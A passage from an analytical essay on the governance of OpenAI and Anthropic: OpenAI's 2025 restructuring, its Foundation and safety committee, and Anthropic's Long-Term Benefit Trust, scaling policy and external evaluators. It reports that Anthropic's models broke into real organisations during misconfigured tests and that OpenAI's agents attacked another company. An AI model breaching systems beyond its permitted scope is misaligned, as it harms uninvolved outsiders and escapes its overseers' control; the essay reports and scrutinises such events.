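Pressure from the attorneys general is still the most convincing explanation for the reversal. Unlike the critics, they had clear authority to go to court. A lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring past the investors' deadlines even if OpenAI eventually won. Investors had meant those deadlines to force a change of structure, but the deadlines also gave the attorneys general leverage over the new structure. The talks were private, so it is not clear whether either attorney general threatened to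 sue or insisted on nonprofit control.

The critics could not block anything themselves, but the timing suggests that they mattered. The petition, the employees' brief and the open letter all appeared in the four weeks before the reversal, and gave two elected officials a detailed legal case and a long list of respectable supporters. OpenAI's decision was, at least in name, much closer to what Not for Private Gain had asked for than to the independent charity the coalition wanted. However, OpenAI had reportedly considered special votes for the nonprofit in February, so the idea cannot have originated with the April campaign.

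Musk's lawsuit seems to have contributed less directly. Obsolete reported that the judge had indicated she could block the restructuring if Musk had the right to sue over it. This uncertainty must have worried investors somewhat. But California's attorney general refused in April to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, and OpenAI's decision of 5 May did not end the case, which went to trial in 2026. Musk's bid may have had more effect than his lawsuit, because it suggested a very high price for the nonprofit's interests. By leaving the nonprofit in control, OpenAI could argue that it did not have to pay for control, while investors still got their uncapped shares.

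This episode reflects poorly on the nonprofit's directors. They were supposed to protect its control of the business, but they proposed to give it up and kept it only after talks with officials who could take them to court. Some of them may have believed that a well-funded OpenAI without nonprofit control would serve humanity better than a poorer one with it. If so, they never published their analysis, and within five months they had adopted a plan meant to provide both the funding and nonprofit control.

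## October 2025: the restructured OpenAI and the conditions set by two states

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a Delaware public benefit corporation in which investors and employees hold ordinary shares. When OpenAI announced its change of plan in May, it did not define the nonprofit's control. It settled the definition in talks with California and Delaware. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection the next day.

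Delaware rarely intervenes in a company's charter, and when it does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital, Jennings's spokesman said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). For OpenAI, Jennings hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis. The Delaware Department of Justice said she legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom it identified as "all of humanity". OpenAI acknowledged making several changes because of the talks. Not for Private Gain counted 20 concessions, most of which both states required in nearly the same words.

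### How the Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors

The Foundation owns OpenAI Group's Class N stock, which lets the Foundation's board appoint all of the company's directors and remove them at any time. This is close to what Michael Dorff recommended in May, because selling ordinary shares cannot dilute the right to appoint directors.

As long as the Foundation holds this stock, OpenAI Group also needs its written approval to:

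- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock or, with an exception for some shares called Class B, create other stock that votes on directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder more than other stockholders

Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but stockholders can also remove them. Not for Private Gain found that the company's charter lets stockholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, with two-thirds of their votes. Delaware's default rules would largely leave removal to the Foundation alone.

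OpenAI Group had seven directors when the deal closed, so its stockholders could remove two of them within a year, though this would be hard. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against the removal, the other stockholders need about 67 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or nine-tenths of their votes. Microsoft could defeat the attempt by abstaining. Even if the attempt succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

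The Foundation's protection will weaken if its stake shrinks, which may happen when OpenAI Group issues new shares or the Foundation sells some of its own to pay for grants. With a 10 percent stake, it could lose a director if three-quarters of the other votes went against it.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock. The board could also consent to a charter amendment that reduces the stock's rights. Its duty to the mission limits both choices, but no outside body has to approve them. The memorandum also doesn't explain the exception for Class B shares. The exception would serve no purpose if those shares never voted on directors, so it may refer to the stockholders' power to remove them.

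### The rule for safety decisions, and the committee that applies it

Until October 2025, OpenAI's managers had to put the mission before profit in everything they did. OpenAI Group's directors now have to do so only on safety and security issues. On those issues, their charter forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests or anything else besides the mission. On other matters, they have the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests.

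For example, the board must ignore lost revenue when deciding whether to postpone a model because its safety tests are incomplete, but it may consider revenue when setting the model's price. Not for Private Gain faulted the strict rule for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

The states did not define "safety and security issues", except to include everything that the Safety and Security Committee decides. The rule could therefore be very broad, since the committee might bring a subject under it by making a decision about it. Directors can also still disagree about what the mission requires. A director could sincerely argue that OpenAI must release a model quickly to stay ahead of less careful competitors, and that it needs the revenue to do so. The director would then be considering stockholders' interests after all, as a means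 of serving humanity, and it would be difficult to prove in court that the director had really been thinking of the share price.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI Group to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Anthropic's Trust has no power this direct, since its trustees can only replace directors. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, testified at trial that the committee had already used its power to delay models.

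Kolter is not allowed to sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings. He receives everything its directors regularly receive and any further information they get about safety. This only partly addresses the problem Toner and McCauley described in 2023, when they could not trust what the chief executive told them. If executives keep something from OpenAI Group's directors, this arrangement does not bring it to Kolter either, and he would have to know enough to ask for it.

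OpenAI Group must give the Foundation staff, research and access to models, free of charge, when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this right to get full-time help, which it probably needs. In November 2025 it had four part-time members: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote Not for Private Gain's statement, said in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *OpenAI* that leaving the work to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode".

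The exact limits of the committee's power are in two documents that OpenAI had not published by September 2026. One is a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, and the other is a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The memorandum mentions oversight of model development as well as releases, but without these documents it is hard to tell whether the committee could stop a training run or the use of a model inside the company.

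Both states also wanted OpenAI Group to keep the OpenAI Charter, including its promise to help a safety-conscious rival instead of racing it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. But the memorandum only requires the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use. Not for Private Gain pointed out that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which does not include it.

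### What the states can do about a breach

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only once California has all the material facts, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Delaware has a similar right to notice, except for a headquarters move.

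Notice gives California three weeks to persuade the Foundation or ask a judge to intervene if it objects, but it does not give the state a veto. The memorandum also requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but does not specify how far in advance. Model releases and appointments of directors require no notice. California can raise these at its regular meetings with OpenAI, held at least twice a year with members of the Foundation's board and quarterly with the company's senior executives. OpenAI Group must also report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission, which is more than Delaware law requires.

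The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the memorandum. The parties did not agree on a penalty for a breach by OpenAI, and no clause would restore the old structure. California could presumably ask the court to order OpenAI to comply. The state agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, so if it was not, California could also argue that its consent never took effect. But the recapitalization would become harder to undo each time new investors bought shares.

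Delaware's statement, by contrast, is a decision by the state that depends on OpenAI's commitments. Whitmer thinks both states can sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" when the public interest required it.

The states also keep their older power over charities. An attorney general could sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duty if they failed to dismiss people who were undermining the mission. But that case would depend on the directors' judgment, which courts are reluctant to second-guess. The new commitments are narrower but easier to enforce. For example, a judge can easily determine whether OpenAI has published its annual report.

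Whitmer expects a stockholders' suit against OpenAI Group's directors to have a better chance of succeeding now that the charter puts the mission first on safety matters. The Foundation easily meets the 2 percent threshold for bringing such a suit, but most of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board and would be defendants.

Since the public still cannot sue, enforcement depends heavily on two elected officials and their successors. California's memorandum stays in force until both parties agree in writing to end it, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state. These benefits give California good reason to want the company to stay, which may make the state more hesitant to sue.

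### The owners, and Microsoft's claim on AGI

At closing, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors shared the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft (2025) valued its own stake at about $135 billion and calculated its percentage as if all convertible interests had become shares. These stakes in the company's value do not determine who appoints its directors.

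The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price exceeds that level. OpenAI called the possible gain "significant" but did not disclose the number of shares. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would reward the Foundation for fast growth and might bias the Safety and Security Committee against delaying a model.

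OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent as well as the states', and it gave up the nonprofit's special claim on AGI as part of the deal. Under the earlier agreement, Microsoft had no rights to AGI once OpenAI's board declared that it had arrived. The new agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. It also required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft did not explain in its announcement who would appoint the panel or what test the panel would apply.

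OpenAI and Microsoft did have a test for AGI, at least for a time. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recalls a 2024 report by The Information that the companies had privately defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum returns owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This differs greatly from the OpenAI Charter, which defines AGI by the work it can do.

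The outside panel that would verify AGI mainly protected Microsoft. OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI would have gained financially from declaring it early. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also have ended then, or in 2030 if that came sooner. Because the two companies had opposite interests, it made sense to have an outside panel decide. But the panel did little for the public, because a finding of AGI would no longer have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models.

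In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone. If so, the panel has probably lost its purpose, since its verdict would no longer affect the payments or the licence.

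Whitmer called the nonprofit's loss of AGI "poignant" and wondered how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefits humanity while licensing it to a company it does not control. The nonprofit's old right to AGI was hard to use, but it let the board decide not to commercialise AGI at all. The Foundation can now keep an AGI system off the market only on safety or security grounds, or by choosing directors who refuse to sell it.

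### What the nonprofit lost with the caps

Under the old terms, the nonprofit received little unless OpenAI became enormously valuable, and then it received nearly everything. It now gets the same share at every level of success. Which is better depends on how much the company is eventually worth and how much the other owners could have received before reaching their caps. OpenAI never published that total, so any comparison needs assumptions. This one uses the following:

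- The company's value is what it eventually pays to all its owners, and it is the same under both structures.
- Under the old terms, the nonprofit owned 2 percent, as press reports suggested in 2023, and got everything above the caps.
- All other owners reach their caps at the same time, and the caps do not rise.
- Under the new terms, the Foundation keeps exactly 26 percent, and its warrant is worth nothing.
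- Control of the company has no value in dollars.

The table shows the result for three possible totals of everyone else's caps. The lowest, $100 billion, matches the reported maximum for the earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total is probably too low for all owners together, because it leaves out later investors and perhaps employees. A total of $1 trillion matches the most that $10 billion of investment could have earned at the original multiple of 100.

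| Company value | New terms: 26 percent | Old terms, caps total $100 billion | Old terms, caps total $1 trillion | Old terms, caps total $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $400 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $4 trillion | $100 billion |
| $50 trillion | $13 trillion | $49.9 trillion | $49 trillion | $40 trillion |

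The exchange leaves the nonprofit worse off if the company is worth more than about 1.35 times the total of the caps. At that value, the other owners' 74 percent under the new terms equals the most they could have received under the old ones. The threshold is $135 billion if the caps total $100 billion, $1.35 trillion if they total $1 trillion, and $13.5 trillion if they total $10 trillion. At a company value of $50 trillion, the nonprofit loses at least $27 trillion under all three totals.

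The caps were due to rise. If they had increased by 20 percent a year, as The Economist reported, a total of $1 trillion would have become about $15 trillion after 15 years, and the company value above which the old terms paid the nonprofit more would have risen to roughly $21 trillion. If the company were worth $5 trillion by then, the nonprofit would have received more under the new terms. At $50 trillion, it would still have received more under the old terms, about $35 trillion instead of $13 trillion.

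The warrant can't easily close a gap of this size. With the caps fixed at $10 trillion, it would have to give the Foundation another $27 trillion if the company were worth $50 trillion. If the share price rises in line with the company's value, the warrant starts to pay at about $5 trillion, so it would have to give the Foundation 60 percent of all growth beyond that point, on top of the Foundation's existing 26 percent. Other investors probably didn't agree to that.

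OpenAI's strongest reply is that the company would be worth more under the new structure, because capped shares made it harder to raise money. That may be true, but the difference would have to be large for the nonprofit to do as well. With caps totalling $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion from a company worth $5 trillion. For its 26 percent stake to be worth as much, the company would have to be worth more than $15 trillion.

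Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* put the transfer from the nonprofit to investors at hundreds of billions of dollars. That estimate is plausible if much of OpenAI's present value comes from a small chance of extreme success. A company with a 1 percent chance of being worth $50 trillion and a 99 percent chance of being worth nothing has an average value of $500 billion. With fixed caps totalling $1 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim on that company would have been worth $490 billion on average, compared with $130 billion for its new shares. But if OpenAI were certain to be worth $500 billion, the old claim would have been worth only $10 billion.

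California agreed not to object in reliance on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, and Delaware had advice from Moelis. Their judgment must have depended on how likely they thought the extreme outcomes were, and the public has not seen those estimates. Whitmer thought the warrant was unlikely to be worthless because advisers were involved, but he doubted it was large enough to replace what the nonprofit had been due under the caps.

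The nonprofit gained a practical benefit because it now owns shares it can sell before AGI arrives. OpenAI promised that the Foundation would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects to the exchange but agrees that the new stake lets the Foundation start spending sooner.

### The argument over the overlapping boards

The final structure leaves the nonprofit in a much stronger position than the December 2024 plan, which would have made it an ordinary minority stockholder. Not for Private Gain called the new structure "a substantial improvement" on that plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Whitmer thought it was harder to call the new structure a great deal when compared with the old one.

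The case that the Foundation's control is illusory starts with the overlap between its board and OpenAI Group's. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, sat on both. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss OpenAI Group's board for favouring profit, those seven would be voting on whether to dismiss themselves. One of them, Altman, also depends on OpenAI Group's directors for his job as chief executive. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had argued before the deal that the nonprofit's control was already only formal, and that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

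OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who serve on both boards do learn more about the company than a separate board would, and lack of information badly weakened the outside directors in 2023. But Kolter's position shows that a director can attend the company's meetings and read its papers without a vote. OpenAI could have given every Foundation director the same access.

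The states did little about the overlap between the two boards. Within a year of the recapitalization, a second Foundation director besides Kolter must be off OpenAI Group's board. On a Foundation board of eight, the two would still need three of the other directors to form a majority. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties from outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer.

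Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, which rules out employees and managers. They must also have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but the board itself decides whether a director meets this test. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, said that OpenAI treats directors as independent if they own no direct stake in it, although several could gain or lose large sums indirectly, depending on what OpenAI does. The memorandum's wording is strict enough to cover such interests. An attorney general could try to enforce it, but would have to show that the board's determination was wrong.

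The recapitalization also changed the rule for dismissing Altman. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a second-hand account of evidence from Musk's expert David Schizer, dismissing him now takes two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. With the boards of October 2025, the difference is smaller than it sounds, because the new rule requires four of six outside directors and the old one would have required five of the Foundation's eight. Altman could have kept his job with three allies under either rule. The Foundation can still replace the directors who protect him, if its own board is willing.

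The Foundation's powers seem too substantial to call "illusory", because investors cannot vote them away and two states can enforce them. The Foundation's control works well against outsiders. As Not for Private Gain noted, if its directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power to appoint and remove directors chiefly strengthens them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. That still has some value, because they can turn down a profitable release that investors want. But the public also needs protection from the directors' own mistakes, and the overlap between the two boards leaves very little of it. Even on the Safety and Security Committee, three of the four members in November 2025 also sat on the board of the company whose releases they can halt.

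## 2024 to mid-2026: Anthropic's trust in operation

In May 2024, about half a year later than Anthropic had planned, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data-software company Confluent. A year later the trustees chose Reed Hastings, who had co-founded Netflix and run it for over 25 years, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Chris Liddell, who had worked in Donald Trump's first White House, joined in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed in April. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority. They held four of seven seats, and Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi held the others.

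### The late majority and the vacant trustee seats

| Date | Event | Directors appointed by the Trust so far |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Planned date of the first appointment | 0 |
| May 2024 | Kreps joins | 1 |
| November 2024 | The Trust gains the right to elect a majority | 1 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 2 |
| November 2025 | Overriding the Trust begins to require larger majorities of stockholders | 2 |
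| February 2026 | Liddell joins | 3 |
| April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 |

Anthropic kept its public promise that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years of May 2023. But the Trust had the right to do so by November 2024 and took about 17 months to use it. Under the original plan, the Trust would have taken over Daniela Amodei's seat and held three of five seats. Instead, she stayed and the board grew, so three appointees were no longer a majority.

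Because of the delay, stockholders did not see how a board with a Trust majority behaved before the override became harder to use in November 2025. This helped the trustees, who were better protected by the time they had their majority.

The chair of the Trust, Neil Buddy Shah, explained why the trustees had picked Hastings and Narasimhan, but not why the appointments took so long. A shortage of trustees probably contributed to the delay. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he ran, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a government job in AI safety. The other three trustees were the only members until June 2025, when Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined them.

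CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported that Cuéllar, a former California judge, became a trustee in January 2026 as the terms of Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson ended. That left three trustees again. Anthropic later announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the trust.

These explanations account better for why trustees left than for why their seats stayed empty. The trustees choose new trustees themselves, so they did not have to wait for stockholders. Suitable people may be hard to find, because many AI experts work for AI developers or own stock in them, and Anthropic needed a year to find the first five trustees. Still, the Trust left two of its five seats empty for more than a year, while it was also supposed to be choosing most of the board.

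### The Trust's role in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic manages dangerous capabilities under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules it first published in September 2023. It tests new models for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards required at each level of ability. The company largely checks its own compliance. In October 2024, it admitted in its public log of policy changes that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of some others (Anthropic 2026).

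Under the second version, which took effect that month, the trustees had a right to be informed and consulted but no vote. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether to release a model. Before releasing it, they had to send the board and the Trust their reports on its capabilities and safeguards. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

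In May 2025, Anthropic loosened the policy so that its security standard for dangerous models no longer had to stop insiders who were either sophisticated or compromised by a foreign state. Previously, the standard had made an exception only for insiders who were both. Anthropic called the revision minor and did not record in its log what the trustees thought of it.

The third version, from February 2026, requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify those dangers. It also gives the Trust its first power of approval. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the trustees and the board must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to existing danger.

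Suppose a new model could help someone attack a power grid, but a competitor already sells one that is nearly as good at it. The new model adds little risk, even though the total danger may be large. If Anthropic wants to release the model for that reason, the trustees must approve the report. An independent check is useful here because any company can make the same argument as long as a competitor is equally careless. But the policy is voluntary, and if Anthropic ignored the trustees, their main remedy would still be to replace directors.

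At first, the new policy required outside review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a high bar for "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

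On 29 April 2026, about two weeks after the Trust gained its majority, Anthropic expanded the trustees' role. They can now request an outside review of a Risk Report without waiting for a model to reach a particular level of capability. Anthropic must get their approval for its choice of reviewers and brief them regularly. The right to approve reviewers may be the most useful of these powers, since a company that picks its own reviewers can pick friendly ones. It is unclear whether Anthropic could refuse a request for a review.

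### The end of the pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risks of its models acceptable whatever its competitors did, and to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced these commitments with recommendations for the whole industry and public goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. The company argued that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

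The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company may achieve little if several others are just as advanced. But a promise to pause matters mainly when competitors keep going, because that is when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, denied that the old policy had simply bound the company, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment.

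In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. But it had created the Trust because it did not think it was enough to leave directors free to put safety first. Without the pledge, a decision to pause depends more on who sits on the board, and therefore on the Trust.

The policy then in force required Anthropic to consult the trustees about the rewrite. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so there was time to consult them properly. But Anthropic did not mention the trustees' advice in its log entry on the new version, and outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees welcomed the change, objected to it or obtained something in return. The trustees may have asked for the powers they received in April, or Anthropic may have offered those powers to answer its critics.

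The Trust had appointed three of the six directors then in office. The policy required the board's approval, so if all six voted, at least one Trust appointee must have supported the change. The votes of those three mattered more because Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, so two of the other three directors were his wife and his brother-in-law.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, issued a statement accusing Anthropic of retreating from its safety commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* named the economist Oliver Hart among the supporters and listed the dropped pledge among the signatories' concerns. If the trustees shared any of these concerns in February, they had no majority to act on them, though they have had one since April.

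### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic's conflict with the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, reached a crisis in the same week as the new policy. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which endangered its business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

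The trustees and their appointees had relevant experience. Anthropic noted when Fontaine became a trustee that he had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the department, and Liddell knew the Trump White House. They may well have advised the company, but it is unclear whether they did. In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record against the critic Nathan Calvin with a list of costly decisions that included the clash. Zvi summarises Amodei's list and Calvin's in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and neither mentions the Trust.

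This dispute was a weak test of the Trust. The founders wanted trustees to step in if the company put profit ahead of its mission, but here the executives accepted a large commercial risk to keep two limits on the use of their technology. Trustees who agreed with them had no reason to intervene. The trustees might have worried that the refusal would damage the company too much, since their duty includes stockholders' interests, but they could only have offered advice or replaced directors. Either would have been difficult in a dispute that reached its crisis within days.

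### The summer breaches

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had misconfigured. The incidents dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. By September there were four known incidents. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, eight weeks to investigate them, according to Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026).

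The breaches are a much better test of the Trust than the dispute with the government. They affected outsiders who had never agreed to take part in Anthropic's tests, the kind of people the company said ordinary corporate governance serves badly. The Trust also had its majority by then, and the trustees had a right to regular briefings. One would expect them at least to ask how the tests had reached real systems and why it took until July to tell the public.

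They also had reason to ask about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin's list of complaints includes the letter and notes that Anthropic later walked it back. A director may have insisted on the correction, but Anthropic's own researchers or public criticism could equally have prompted it.

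Amodei remained chief executive, and the Trust had not removed Hastings, Liddell or Narasimhan, who were still directors in October. It is much harder to tell whether the trustees questioned the executives, threatened to replace someone or requested an outside review. Anthropic could keep all of that confidential, and the policy's requirement to brief the trustees does not oblige anyone to publish their replies. Public silence is therefore poor evidence that the trustees did nothing, but Anthropic cannot expect outsiders to give it credit for confidential oversight.

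The board appears to have taken on some responsibility for safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its public stock offering describes a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, both Trust appointees, and names Hastings as lead independent director. It is unclear whether the board set up the committee before or after the breaches, or whether the committee can stop a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can.

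### The viral report about Anthropic's "safety watchdog"

In a post on X on 14 September 2026, Bass (2026) published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and demanded a congressional investigation. The post drew nearly five million views within days. The watchdog in the headline of Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* is METR, though readers could easily take it to mean the Trust. Amodei had just proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators such as METR work inside them with the same access as employees.

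Bass argued that Anthropic's stock indirectly funds METR. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, put his shares into a charitable foundation, Good Ventures. Bass claimed that Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of a network of organisations that includes METR, and that the value of its shares had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argued that METR therefore could not harm Anthropic without putting its own funding at risk, and was in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

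Protos did not verify the claims, but its reporting allows a partial check. Forbes had estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Bass therefore presented the top of that estimate as a minimum. His claim that these shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio is hard to confirm, because the foundation's latest tax filing does not list Anthropic by name. The payroll claim conflicts with METR's own account. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, and has never taken payment for an assessment that names a company.

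Moskovitz replied that the shares were all in the foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, another organisation in Bass's chain, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his group. Neither reply fully answers the charge, because a foundation can give away more money if Anthropic's stock rises, even if no one gains personally. Still, Bass identified a possible motive but did not show that METR had softened a finding. METR has questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report, though it agreed that the risk was low, as Zvi noted.

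In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) made a stronger case that relies less on money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. He also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

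The dispute concerns the Trust indirectly, mainly because the Responsible Scaling Policy requires the trustees to approve the reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports and calls for those reviewers to be "disinterested". If Anthropic proposes METR, the trustees must decide whether its funding and friendships disqualify it. They could also ask for a second reviewer from outside this social circle. It is unclear whether they must also approve evaluators who work inside the company or investigate incidents. A weaker connection is that METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded before he became a trustee, but he had left the Trust more than two years before Bass's post.

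### A good-governance body or an AI safety body

After reading Anthropic's filing, Zvi concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The appointments support his view. All four directors are experienced executives, and none made a career in AI safety, though the board used to include Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance. The Trust lost its only technical safety researcher when Christiano left, and the later trustees are experts in national security, law and economics.

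AI Lab Watch had questioned whether the Trust could defy stockholders. The appointments do not settle that question, because ordinary investors might have chosen the same four people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, describes the Trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The charge of opacity is the best supported. There is less evidence that the trustees are weak, since outsiders would be unlikely to know if they had won an argument in private.

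Anthropic would probably reply that it never meant the trustees to run a safety department. In 2023 it wrote that it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or "ordinary commercial strategy". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they act only through directors. Experienced executives may be better at overseeing a company than safety specialists, and inexperience was one reason OpenAI's board lost control in November 2023. Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines in an industry that has to prove a product's safety before selling it, and that experience may be closer to the board's task than a career in software.

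But good governance is not enough if the directors cannot recognise a technical danger, or if they trust executives who underestimate it. The same 2023 announcement promised trustees with "deep expertise" in areas key to the company's mission, and listed AI safety first among their backgrounds. Zvi's description therefore seems right for the people the Trust has chosen, but less so for the powers it has held since April 2026. Trustees without technical training can request a review by people who have it, and can reject reviewers who are too close to the company.

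## 2026: the OpenAI Foundation's control in practice

The OpenAI Foundation's first year in control of OpenAI Group was easier to follow from outside than the work of Anthropic's trustees, largely because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI required many of the people involved to testify. That year, OpenAI's agents attacked another company. OpenAI also halted parts of its training more than once, released a model it had placed in its highest risk category for cybersecurity, and began preparing to sell shares to the public.

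### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He first sued in February 2024, withdrew that suit, and in August filed the one that went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI had breached it by turning to profit, and that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that he wanted the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its own nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring.

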